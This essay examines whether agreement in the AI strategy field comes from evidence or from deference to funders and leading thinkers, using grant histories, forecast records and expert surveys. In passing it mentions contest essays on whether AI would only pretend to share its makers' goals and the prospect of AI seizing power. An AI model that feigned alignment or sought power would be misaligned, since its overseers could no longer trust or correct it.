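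They also disagreed about why there were so few right-of-centre groups. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars were available, but that he had searched for years and found too few promising projects. Habryka thought Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. Both could be right, because a funder will find few applicants if potential founders have heard that it isn't interested. A donor's preferences could then narrow the range of political views in AI strategy even if the donor never rejected an application.

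### Work and belief

There is strong evidence that the work depended on money. Researchers lost salaries they had been promised, and Lightcone cut its spending by more than half. One donor was uncomfortable with a whole topic and didn't fund it for more than a year, even though Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there, still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. A large funder's grants are therefore an unreliable guide even to its own staff's beliefs.

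Work can continue after a large funder leaves if others are willing to pay for it, so these cases provide little evidence about whether people's beliefs depend on funding. Lightcone's new donors feared advanced AI, as its previous donors had, so its staff never had to test whether they would hold the same views if nobody would pay them to act on them.

The people who visibly stayed in the field were also the least likely to drift away. LessWrong was discussing dangerous AI years before Open Philanthropy began funding the subject, so Open Philanthropy's grants can't have created the belief there. Someone who entered the field on a Future Fund grant in the spring of 2022 would be a better test of whether people's views depend on funding. The fund made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students to do summer research, mostly on AI safety. If some of those students lost interest and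 took jobs outside the field, few people in it would have noticed.

A field can look more convinced after people leave it. Suppose 80 of 100 funded researchers expect a catastrophe, and 40 of the 100, including 32 of the believers, lose their grants. Half of those 32 then change their minds and leave. The eight sceptics who lost grants also leave. A survey of the field would now find that 64 of the remaining 76 researchers, or 84%, expect a catastrophe, up from 80%, even though 16 people had stopped believing in one.

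Other events at the time also changed people's opinions, in both directions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the Future Fund's staff resigned, which gave people a new reason to take AI seriously. The fraud at FTX gave people a reason other than money to leave effective altruism. Suppose half of all grantees were worried about AI before the collapse, ChatGPT raised that share by 20 percentage points, and losing a grant lowered it by 10. Then 60% of the people who lost grants would be worried afterwards, and anyone who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that losing the money had not weakened their beliefs.

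There is a little evidence on whether funding affects outward agreement. After Lightcone lost its funding, Habryka wrote publicly that the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". He was already a known critic, and he was criticizing the funders rather than the case for AI risk. But Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that Moskovitz's decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, and said he had not intended it. People who are careful about what they say around a donor may also keep some doubts about AI to themselves.

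The Future Fund's collapse could still provide a better test. Some grantees received their money before November 2022, while others with approved grants did not. In many cases the difference may have depended almost entirely on when the paperwork went through. Someone with the fund's records could trace both groups, including people who left the field, and ask what they now expect from AI. Their original applications might show what they believed before the collapse. The threat of clawbacks would complicate the comparison, since grantees who had been paid also had reason to worry about money.

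## What happened when influential people changed their minds

Several leading figures in AI strategy have publicly changed their minds, and the dates of these changes give another way to look for deference. If people defer to a leader, they should change their views soon after the leader does and cite the leader as their reason. If they respond to evidence, they should change their views when it appears, some of them before the leader, and be able to say what that evidence was.

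Suppose ten forecasters all move their predicted dates earlier in the same year. If they respond to news independently and equally fast, the best-known forecaster has a one in ten chance of moving first. If the other nine defer to that forecaster, the chance is 100%. Seeing that forecaster move first therefore multiplies the odds of deference by ten. But people often become well known because they notice things early. If this forecaster would have moved first half the time without any deference, the same observation only doubles the odds.

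Shared news is a bigger problem, as it was with the people who lost grants. The release of ChatGPT could have led everyone to revise their views at about the same time, even if none of them had spoken to each other. Publication dates can also mislead. A leader might tell friends about a change of mind in March and publish it in August, and a friend who posted in June would appear to have changed their mind first.

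The timing test works best when a leader changes position or leaves the field for a reason unrelated to the evidence, because anyone who then changes course is probably responding to the leader. Such events are rare in AI strategy, but three economists found 452 of them in biology and medicine.

### When star scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how small research areas changed after a leading scientist died. The 452 scientists they studied died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They defined each area using software that finds papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, so the boundaries did not depend on who had worked with whom. They then compared changes in 3,076 areas that lost a leading scientist with changes over the same years in 31,142 similar areas whose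 leading scientists were still alive, which removes trends common to both groups.

After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, this increase had fully offset the decline. It was largest among the most cited work, with about 38% more outsiders' papers in the top 1% for citations and no increase in the bottom quarter. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the area before, and they tended to draw on newer ideas from elsewhere.

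The stars had not kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders published about 13% more papers after the deaths of the more cited stars, compared with 4% more after the deaths of the less cited. A star's co-authors may also have kept outsiders away. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders published 14% more papers where few of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, but their output did not rise where more co-authors did. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because areas with well-placed co-authors may differ in other ways.

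A field can therefore look more settled than it is because people with other ideas have gone to work elsewhere. A survey of AI strategists would miss people who considered the field, saw that a few well-known thinkers dominated it, and chose something else. But the newcomers in biology seldom overturned the star's findings. They mostly took the same questions in new directions, so the study is better evidence about what prominent people cause a field to work on than about whether they cause it to believe something false.

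Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI strategy is such a field. It has no large public funder whose records show who entered and left. Counting papers also doesn't show what anyone believes. Most importantly, a leader who changes position can still argue for the new one, and may attract more attention than before. The departures of Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson from Open Philanthropy were not much like deaths either, since all three still work on AI.

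### Holden Karnofsky, 2012 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, from people including Carl Shulman. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI, but he did not think donors could do much good by supporting the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. His best-known objection was that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would act on its own conclusion. Karnofsky thought very capable AI would probably work as a tool by default, and that this would be much safer. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear published answer. Muehlhauser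 later joined Open Philanthropy.

Even as a critic, Karnofsky took the danger seriously. He thought a superintelligent agent was more than 90% likely to cause a disaster, even if its designers had worked hard to give it good goals. He also considered existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. So his later change of mind was mainly about whether AI would take this form and whether anyone could usefully work on the problem.

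By 2016 Karnofsky was making AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

Karnofsky's explanation, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, is at least as much about other people's opinions as about AI itself. In 2012 he had assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he heard more about what AI researchers thought, and many seemed uninterested in the subject without having a particular reason to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it was published in 2014, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was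 a real problem. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He had also learned more about machine learning, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky made a prediction about the experts and changed his mind when it failed, which is better than adopting a friend's view. But the failed prediction gave him a reason to drop an objection, and only indirectly a reason to believe the original claim. If AI researchers had no good reply ready, it may be because few had thought about the question. Karnofsky recognised this and concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

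He may also have counted some evidence twice. He thought better of the effective altruism community because it had noticed AI risk early, and he says this higher opinion made him more inclined to believe its arguments, including those about AI. Nothing had happened by 2016 to show that the fears were correct, so part of the community's good record was that he had come to agree with it. He resolved to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists gave serious attention, and less to whether recognised experts had endorsed them.

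Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shulman had reached this view years before Karnofsky. Elon Musk had also paid for most of an AI safety research programme that Open Philanthropy joined in 2015. So Karnofsky began as a follower, though he argued at length and took about eight years to adopt the view.

After changing his mind, Karnofsky became someone others could follow. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) calls his move from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on this work. The organisation had deliberately given its leaders' personal judgement a lot of weight. Many people entered the field with its money after 2016, but their timing reveals little about whether they deferred to him. They would have arrived after he changed his mind whether they were copying him, had believed the same thing for years, or had studied the question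 once they were paid to.

### Ajeya Cotra, 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given it about a 15% chance by 2036.

She had three main reasons. AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She thought it more plausible that systems could learn what they needed from short tasks, which takes much less computation than learning from long ones. She had also lowered her bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the ten-year change came from redefining the milestone.

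Cotra was the most popular authority on timelines, but some of the people who might have been expected to defer to her had moved to shorter timelines before she did. She noted that very short timelines had already become a lot more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community. Kokotajlo had used Cotra's own spreadsheet to get a date of about 2030. Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten.

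Stein-Perlman (2022) shared her new date on the EA Forum the same day, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and urged people to read or at least skim the original. One reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, in case people thought they were "ok until 2040".

Readers who commented on Cotra's post itself mostly argued with it:

- One thought that regulation could delay AI by decades, and that forecasts which ignored this would look bad in hindsight.
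- Another asked whether she still assumed that algorithms became twice as efficient every two and a half years, when newer data suggested a doubling every year. This was the input that later proved most seriously wrong.
- A third plotted her probabilities and found that they implied a 23% chance of transformative AI between 2036 and 2040 if it had not arrived by 2036. The calculation is (50 − 35)/(100 − 35), and the reader thought the answer was too high.

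These readers were checking Cotra's work, and one of them found its weakest point. But people who comment on a long technical post are unusually likely to argue, and there would be no record of someone who quietly replaced 2050 with 2040. A person who weighted Cotra's date and their own equally would have moved by five years when hers moved by ten, without looking at any new evidence about AI.

Her change of definition could have provided a cleaner test of deference than most, because it gave others no new evidence about the world. Anyone who kept their own definition but adopted the full ten-year change was deferring to her. Clarke surveyed people that October about whom they deferred to, but did not compare their dates from before and after August.

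### Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI

MIRI had spent most of its history looking for technical ways to make advanced AI safe. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", a judgement that MIRI's 2024 strategy update cites. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He argued that humanity was very likely doomed because making AI safe was extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan for doing it, but that people should still try to improve the odds. Although the title was partly an April Fool's joke, his pessimism was sincere, and he had said much the same the previous November.

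In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that the organization had become increasingly pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time. The next year it brought out *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before.

MIRI's admission that its research failed is more believable because MIRI depends on donations for research and had little reason to announce the failure. But the admission is better evidence about MIRI's approach than about the problem, because another team with different methods might do better, as many people at the AI companies expect.

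One reply to Yudkowsky, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised his claim that humanity was probably doomed, accepted it for the sake of argument, and disputed only the attitude he recommended. That is a legitimate way to argue, but if enough people do it, a claim can become the starting point for a discussion without anyone having defended it.

Still, most of the field did not follow Yudkowsky to near-certainty. In the summit poll nearly four years later, the median estimate was 25%. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that people in AI strategy believe whatever their founding thinkers do. He may still have influenced them, since someone who would have said 10% without him might say 25% after years of reading him.

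Others turned to public advocacy before MIRI did. According to Scott Alexander, the wider community became interested in a pause after ChatGPT came out, while MIRI changed its priorities only in 2024. One reader of MIRI's announcement had hoped for the change "for a while", and argued that if safety research can't keep up with AI progress, people have to slow that progress down. This reason did not depend on MIRI's authority.

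### Daniel Kokotajlo, 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's median date had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. By early 2026 he gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Spreading the 35% evenly over that term's four years puts his median at about the middle of 2031. The two forecasts may not use quite the same milestone, so the size of the change is approximate.

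He had become the best-known advocate of very short timelines, so moving to a later date was awkward for him. The change is hard to explain as an attempt to please an audience drawn by the 2027 date.

Events in 2025 gave others reasons to move the same way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took OpenAI's new model as some evidence that training on more text alone was bringing smaller gains. It also extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI could complete. If that length doubled every 170 days, AI would reach month-long tasks, with 80% reliability, in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, or a nearly 400-fold increase. Anyone can check this reasoning or substitute a different doubling time without trusting Redwood.

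Kokotajlo was moving towards the 2031 median of his co-author, Eli Lifland. They may have influenced each other or responded to the same months of slow progress. Both were very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's 80% range was 2028 to 2165. A three-year change in the median is small compared with ranges that wide, but a follower who remembers only the median year will think the forecast has changed a lot.

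### Alexander Berger, March 2026

Berger moved in the opposite direction, and by March 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, he cited the rising capability measurements and the release of stronger models after what may have been a lull in mid-2025. He also cited AI systems that had done large parts of real engineering projects, including a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). New models were also reaching benchmarks much sooner than most superforecasters and subject experts had predicted.

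He was one of the last to adopt these views, which his colleagues had held for years. Early in 2025, before he announced his change of mind, the organisation had already set itself the goal of being ready to act faster if timelines turned out to be short.

Berger was partly deferring to the people with short timelines, since he gave them more credit than before. But he did so because their predictions had been more accurate than his, which is a much stronger reason to defer than their reputation.

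He joked that timelines seem to get longer in the summer and shorter in the winter. If that is partly true, much of the field is reacting to the same few model releases. So people who change their timelines in the same month may not be copying one another.

Berger's letter will also make later changes of mind harder to interpret. Claire Zabel was building a team to find projects that would be useful if timelines were short. Researchers who shorten their timelines after March 2026 may be responding to the same evidence as Berger or to what his organisation now wants to fund.

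### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Nolan and Forlini reported that President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

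The employees spoke before their bosses did, so they were not repeating a position their companies had already made public, though they may have known what the bosses thought in private. Their signatures are not 1,100 independent opinions, because each person could see that colleagues were signing and they all signed the same text. That would be true of any open letter, whether or not the critics who saw a coordinated campaign were right.

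The other company leaders were probably not deferring to Amodei, since all four men run companies that compete to build the most capable models. But their timing is poor evidence that they had just changed their minds. A leader who had wanted a slowdown for years would still have had reason to keep quiet, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Once one of them had spoken, the others could agree with little risk. They could also gain from agreeing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

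The leaders' next actions are more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but wanted outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly as measured by how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Anthropic and OpenAI had evidently worked out their own plans, though each also had an interest in rules it could easily meet.

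The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI timelines in autumn 2026. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Many people had reached that view long before Patel, including some he had interviewed. But a major reason he gave was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and the timing is consistent with that. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in October. If he had been deferring to his guests, he could have changed his mind at almost any time in the previous few years.

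The same results did not persuade everyone he talked to. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

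## Telling earned agreement from monoculture

Nobody can rerun the history of AI strategy without its largest funder or its founding thinkers. But an outsider can still look for signs that its members would have disagreed had the evidence been different. Six tests are cheap enough to try:

1. Trace each opinion to its source.
2. Remove one funder or thinker and see what agreement remains.
3. Compare the field with outsiders who have different money and contacts.
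4. Check forecasts that people made in advance.
5. Find out what it costs to disagree.
6. Pay for the best counter-argument and see whether anyone moves.

### Tracing sources and removing people

Tracing an opinion means asking people why they hold it, then asking whoever they name, until you reach someone who examined the evidence. A careers article from 80,000 Hours claimed that "many experts now think" current methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. An outside reviewer objected that "now" implied a growing number and asked for a source. A leading figure at Anthropic replied that the number was growing and that the point was too important to leave out just because it was hard to measure, and the article's author kept the sentence.

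The author later explained that the article's claim also relied on conversations with other people in the field and on surveys of AI researchers, and admitted that a footnote would have helped. The reviewer thought the claim was probably true. But someone who read the article and then heard the same thing at Anthropic might have counted them as two independent sources, even though the article partly relied on Anthropic's word.

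Tracing catches this kind of double-counting, but it doesn't show whether people checked what they repeated. Many will also have forgotten where they first heard it. And even when two people's views trace back to different sources, those sources may have used the same faulty method.

The removal test measures how much of a result depends on one person or group. Carlsmith's twelve outside reviewers gave probabilities of catastrophe with a mean of about 17% and a median of about 3%. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, later wrote *AI 2027* together. Without them, the mean falls to 11% and the median to 2%. So the mean depended heavily on these two reviewers, but the median hardly did.

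Whoever runs this test should choose whom to remove by their connections, not their answers, since removing enough believers will make any consensus disappear. The test also can't undo what the remaining people learned from those removed. Sometimes nobody would be left. For example, Open Philanthropy chose all twelve reviewers, so their answers can't show what reviewers chosen by someone else would have thought.

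### What outsiders think

The most useful outsiders know the subject but don't depend on the field's funders or friendships. AI researchers are an obvious choice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued without major disruption.

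Other respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation*, and their combined answer was 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years.

A second difference in wording changed the answers. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a date 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 14 years between the researchers' 2047 and the safety leaders' median of 2033. So a sceptic who cites 2116 and a believer who cites 2047 can both be quoting the survey correctly.

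Adamczewski (2024) combined the two questions in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and recommended reporting a range. In this analysis, the median researcher gave full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of answers for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, too wide a spread to be a consensus that the safety leaders could be defying.

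The survey is more informative about catastrophe. Depending on the wording, the median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have learned their answer from its leading thinkers. But they may have chosen 5% because it sounds suitably small, so their agreement that the danger isn't negligible only modestly supports *bad*.

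Only 15% of the researchers invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did so, and one reader suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said the social impact of advanced AI was a particular interest of theirs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the bias could also run the other way, since people who make a career of AI research may be optimistic about it.

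Self-selection has a much larger effect when people know what they are signing up for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before hearing any arguments at the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Some of the audience had presumably heard the arguments before.

The people who write the questions may still be insiders. AI Impacts had a grant from the FTX Future Fund to repeat its survey. It says in its FAQ that it has little reason to please any one funder because money for such work has been easy to find, and that spending much of the money on paying respondents reduces bias. This is a good defense of the results but a weaker defense of the choice of subject, since a group with other concerns might have asked more about copyright or jobs.

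The Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but its results have often been awkward for people with short timelines. It regularly polls a panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The definition was demanding, since AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Still, a 17-year gap from the safety leaders is hard to explain by definitions alone.

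The panel is moving towards the safety leaders' view on *big*. In summer 2025, 38% of the experts thought that by 2040 AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity. Nine months later, 53% of the same people did. They also disagree a good deal with one another. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each person's own uncertainty.

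Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of its staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

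In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff seem to connect automation with unemployment much as the other group does, but they expect faster progress. This may be because they use the newest models all day, because people with such expectations apply to Anthropic, or because they talk mostly to one another. Anthropic could find out more by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later.

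It is somewhat reassuring when outsiders agree with the field, but their disagreement is harder to interpret because they may be more independent and also wrong.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts can show which group was wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

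The table adds two results from the Forecasting Research Institute and one from the *AI 2027* team. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did so in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
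| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | It apparently did so in September 2026, though formal validation could take years |
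| Pace of measurable progress in 2025 | 100% (*AI 2027*) | About 65%, later revised to 75% |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the comparison after the Olympiad. The result raises the odds that the experts had the better model of AI progress by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. But both groups forecast poorly, since both thought a gold medal very unlikely.

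*AI 2027* is the only forecast in the table that clearly predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions and reported this error in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their revenue forecast, however, was too low. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

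This record has two weaknesses. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and chose which forecasts to score, though he marked himself down for several. More importantly, the six successes for people who expected fast progress are not independent, because mathematics scores, performance on software tasks and revenue all rise when models improve. Anyone who guessed right about the overall trend would do well on most of them.

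Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record therefore supports people who expected AI's abilities to grow quickly, but so far it provides little evidence about explosive economic growth. It contains no forecasts about catastrophe that anyone can score. Being right about mathematics benchmarks is limited evidence of good judgement about whether an AI system will seize power.

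### The price of disagreement

Silence is evidence of agreement only if people could have disagreed safely. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 members doubt a claim, and three quarters of the doubters keep quiet to protect their jobs. An outsider would hear 80 people for the claim and five against, and conclude that 94% of the field believes it.

In December 2021, the existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described what happened when they wrote a paper criticising the field's methods and its reliance on a few funders. They said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over it, and that some colleagues had warned them that publishing could cost them funding. They published anyway, and many people in the field read and debated the paper. In 2022, effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their own movement. The contest shows a real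 appetite for criticism, though an essay prize would do little to make up for losing a career.

Other critics have had an easier time. In late 2025, users of the EA Forum noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported the answers to a question about three scenarios for AI progress. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge events, but the Institute had presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The blogger titotal discussed the mistake with the Institute and published a full explanation. The Institute corrected both its report and its post (see the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*), and a critic publicly thanked it.

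Being able to object without penalty is of little use if nobody has to answer the objection. The reviewer of the 80,000 Hours article also seems to have objected without penalty, but the objection changed nothing at the time. The author had closed the comment thread, the reviewer reopened it to insist that the point mattered, and the author closed it again.

These are only three cases, but they fit a plausible pattern in which people risk little by pointing out a technical error and more by criticising funders or the field's basic premises. Moskovitz has accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, which fits the pattern too. Some sceptics may never attend the field's events. A writer for Understanding AI went to The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and found many people who expected human-level AI soon but fewer who thought AI practically useless.

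When dissent can seriously harm a person's career, outsiders should give less weight to the absence of critics and more to anonymous surveys. That harm doesn't show that the majority is wrong. A biologist who rejected evolution would find it hard to get a job, even though evolution is true.

### Paying to be proved wrong

A funder can try to offset these costs by paying its critics. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that changed its staff's minds about AI. It first published its probabilities, including a 15% chance that losing control of AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The largest prizes depended on how far an essay moved these probabilities. The design was unusually good because the staff could not later pretend they had agreed with the winner all along. But the fund collapsed before it chose any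 winners.

Open Philanthropy's contest of 2023 was smaller. It paid $225,000 to six entries, in prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, and most of the winners argued for less alarm:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors who expected either an AI boom or human extinction would save less, which would push up interest rates. Rates were low, so markets apparently expected neither.
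- Quintin Pope disputed a popular analogy with human evolution, which some people use to argue that AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.
- David Wheaton put the chance that AI would by default only pretend to share its makers' goals below 1%.
- *Dissolving AI Risk*, with its headline estimate of 1.6%, also won a prize.

Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to reward people who disagreed with it. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and no published before-and-after probabilities show whether any judge's estimates changed. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety later rose steeply, so the essays can't have persuaded it that the danger was negligible.

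In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts on AI who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and measured how much their views changed. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

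This result suggests that neither side held its view simply because it hadn't heard the other's arguments. The sceptics had heard the case for worrying at length from people who believed it. The worried participants had heard the best objections that 11 capable sceptics could offer, and mostly kept their views. But people may hold firm because their reasons are good or because they are stubborn, and the experiment doesn't show which. Superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI's abilities, which is a reason to trust the sceptics somewhat less. Their doubts about catastrophe also depended on their views of how slowly societies change and how well people respond to danger, and benchmark scores are little evidence of either.

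A bet is another way to reward disagreement with money. One EA Forum user offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, and approached several prominent people who worry about AI, but none accepted. The user suspected that they didn't really believe in short timelines, but their refusal is only weak evidence of that. Another forum member replied that someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has little use for the winnings. Anyone whose median date was after 2028 also had no reason to accept.

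### A claim that events have tested

By the early 2020s, many people in AI strategy agreed that AI's abilities would advance faster than most experts expected. The claim does fairly well on the six tests:

- **Sources.** Many people's dates came from Bio Anchors, but that report turned out to be too slow, so the people who did best had departed from it. Others relied on METR's measurements or on their own experience with the models. There were several sources, though most of them extended similar trends.
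- **Removal.** Without Coefficient Giving and its grantees, the heads of AI companies would still have predicted fast progress. They had products to sell, which is a different bias from a philanthropist's.
- **Outsiders.** Most disagreed, and then moved. Between 2022 and 2023 the AI researchers' combined date for machines that can do every task came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.
- **Track record.** The outsiders were too slow on nearly every measure.
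- **Dissent.** People with long timelines could say so in public, and Ege Erdil still does. Saying so seems to have cost them little.
- **Paid argument.** Open Philanthropy paid for essays against short timelines. Halperin and colleagues' argument from interest rates was about an economic transformation, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it.

A community that always predicted fast progress would also have been right in these years, whatever evidence it had. But Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates when progress seemed slow in 2025, which is some evidence that he was responding to events rather than just repeating a slogan.

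### A claim that events have not tested

The other claim is that campaigning for a government-enforced slowdown is the best use of the field's effort. Many people in AI strategy now believe something like this, though Alexander's critics and allies show that the view is far from unanimous.

Tracing the agreement to its origins gives a worrying result, because Alexander's account suggests that some newer members adopted the conclusion without the reasons for it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can't be counted as supporters, because they asked for something narrower.

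The claim has more support when the largest funder, Good Ventures, is excluded. MIRI and Lightcone lost or never had much of Good Ventures' support, and MIRI still made policy its priority in 2024. But Good Ventures' preferences influenced which policy groups existed, and no calculation can recover the proposals that other groups would have made if they had been founded.

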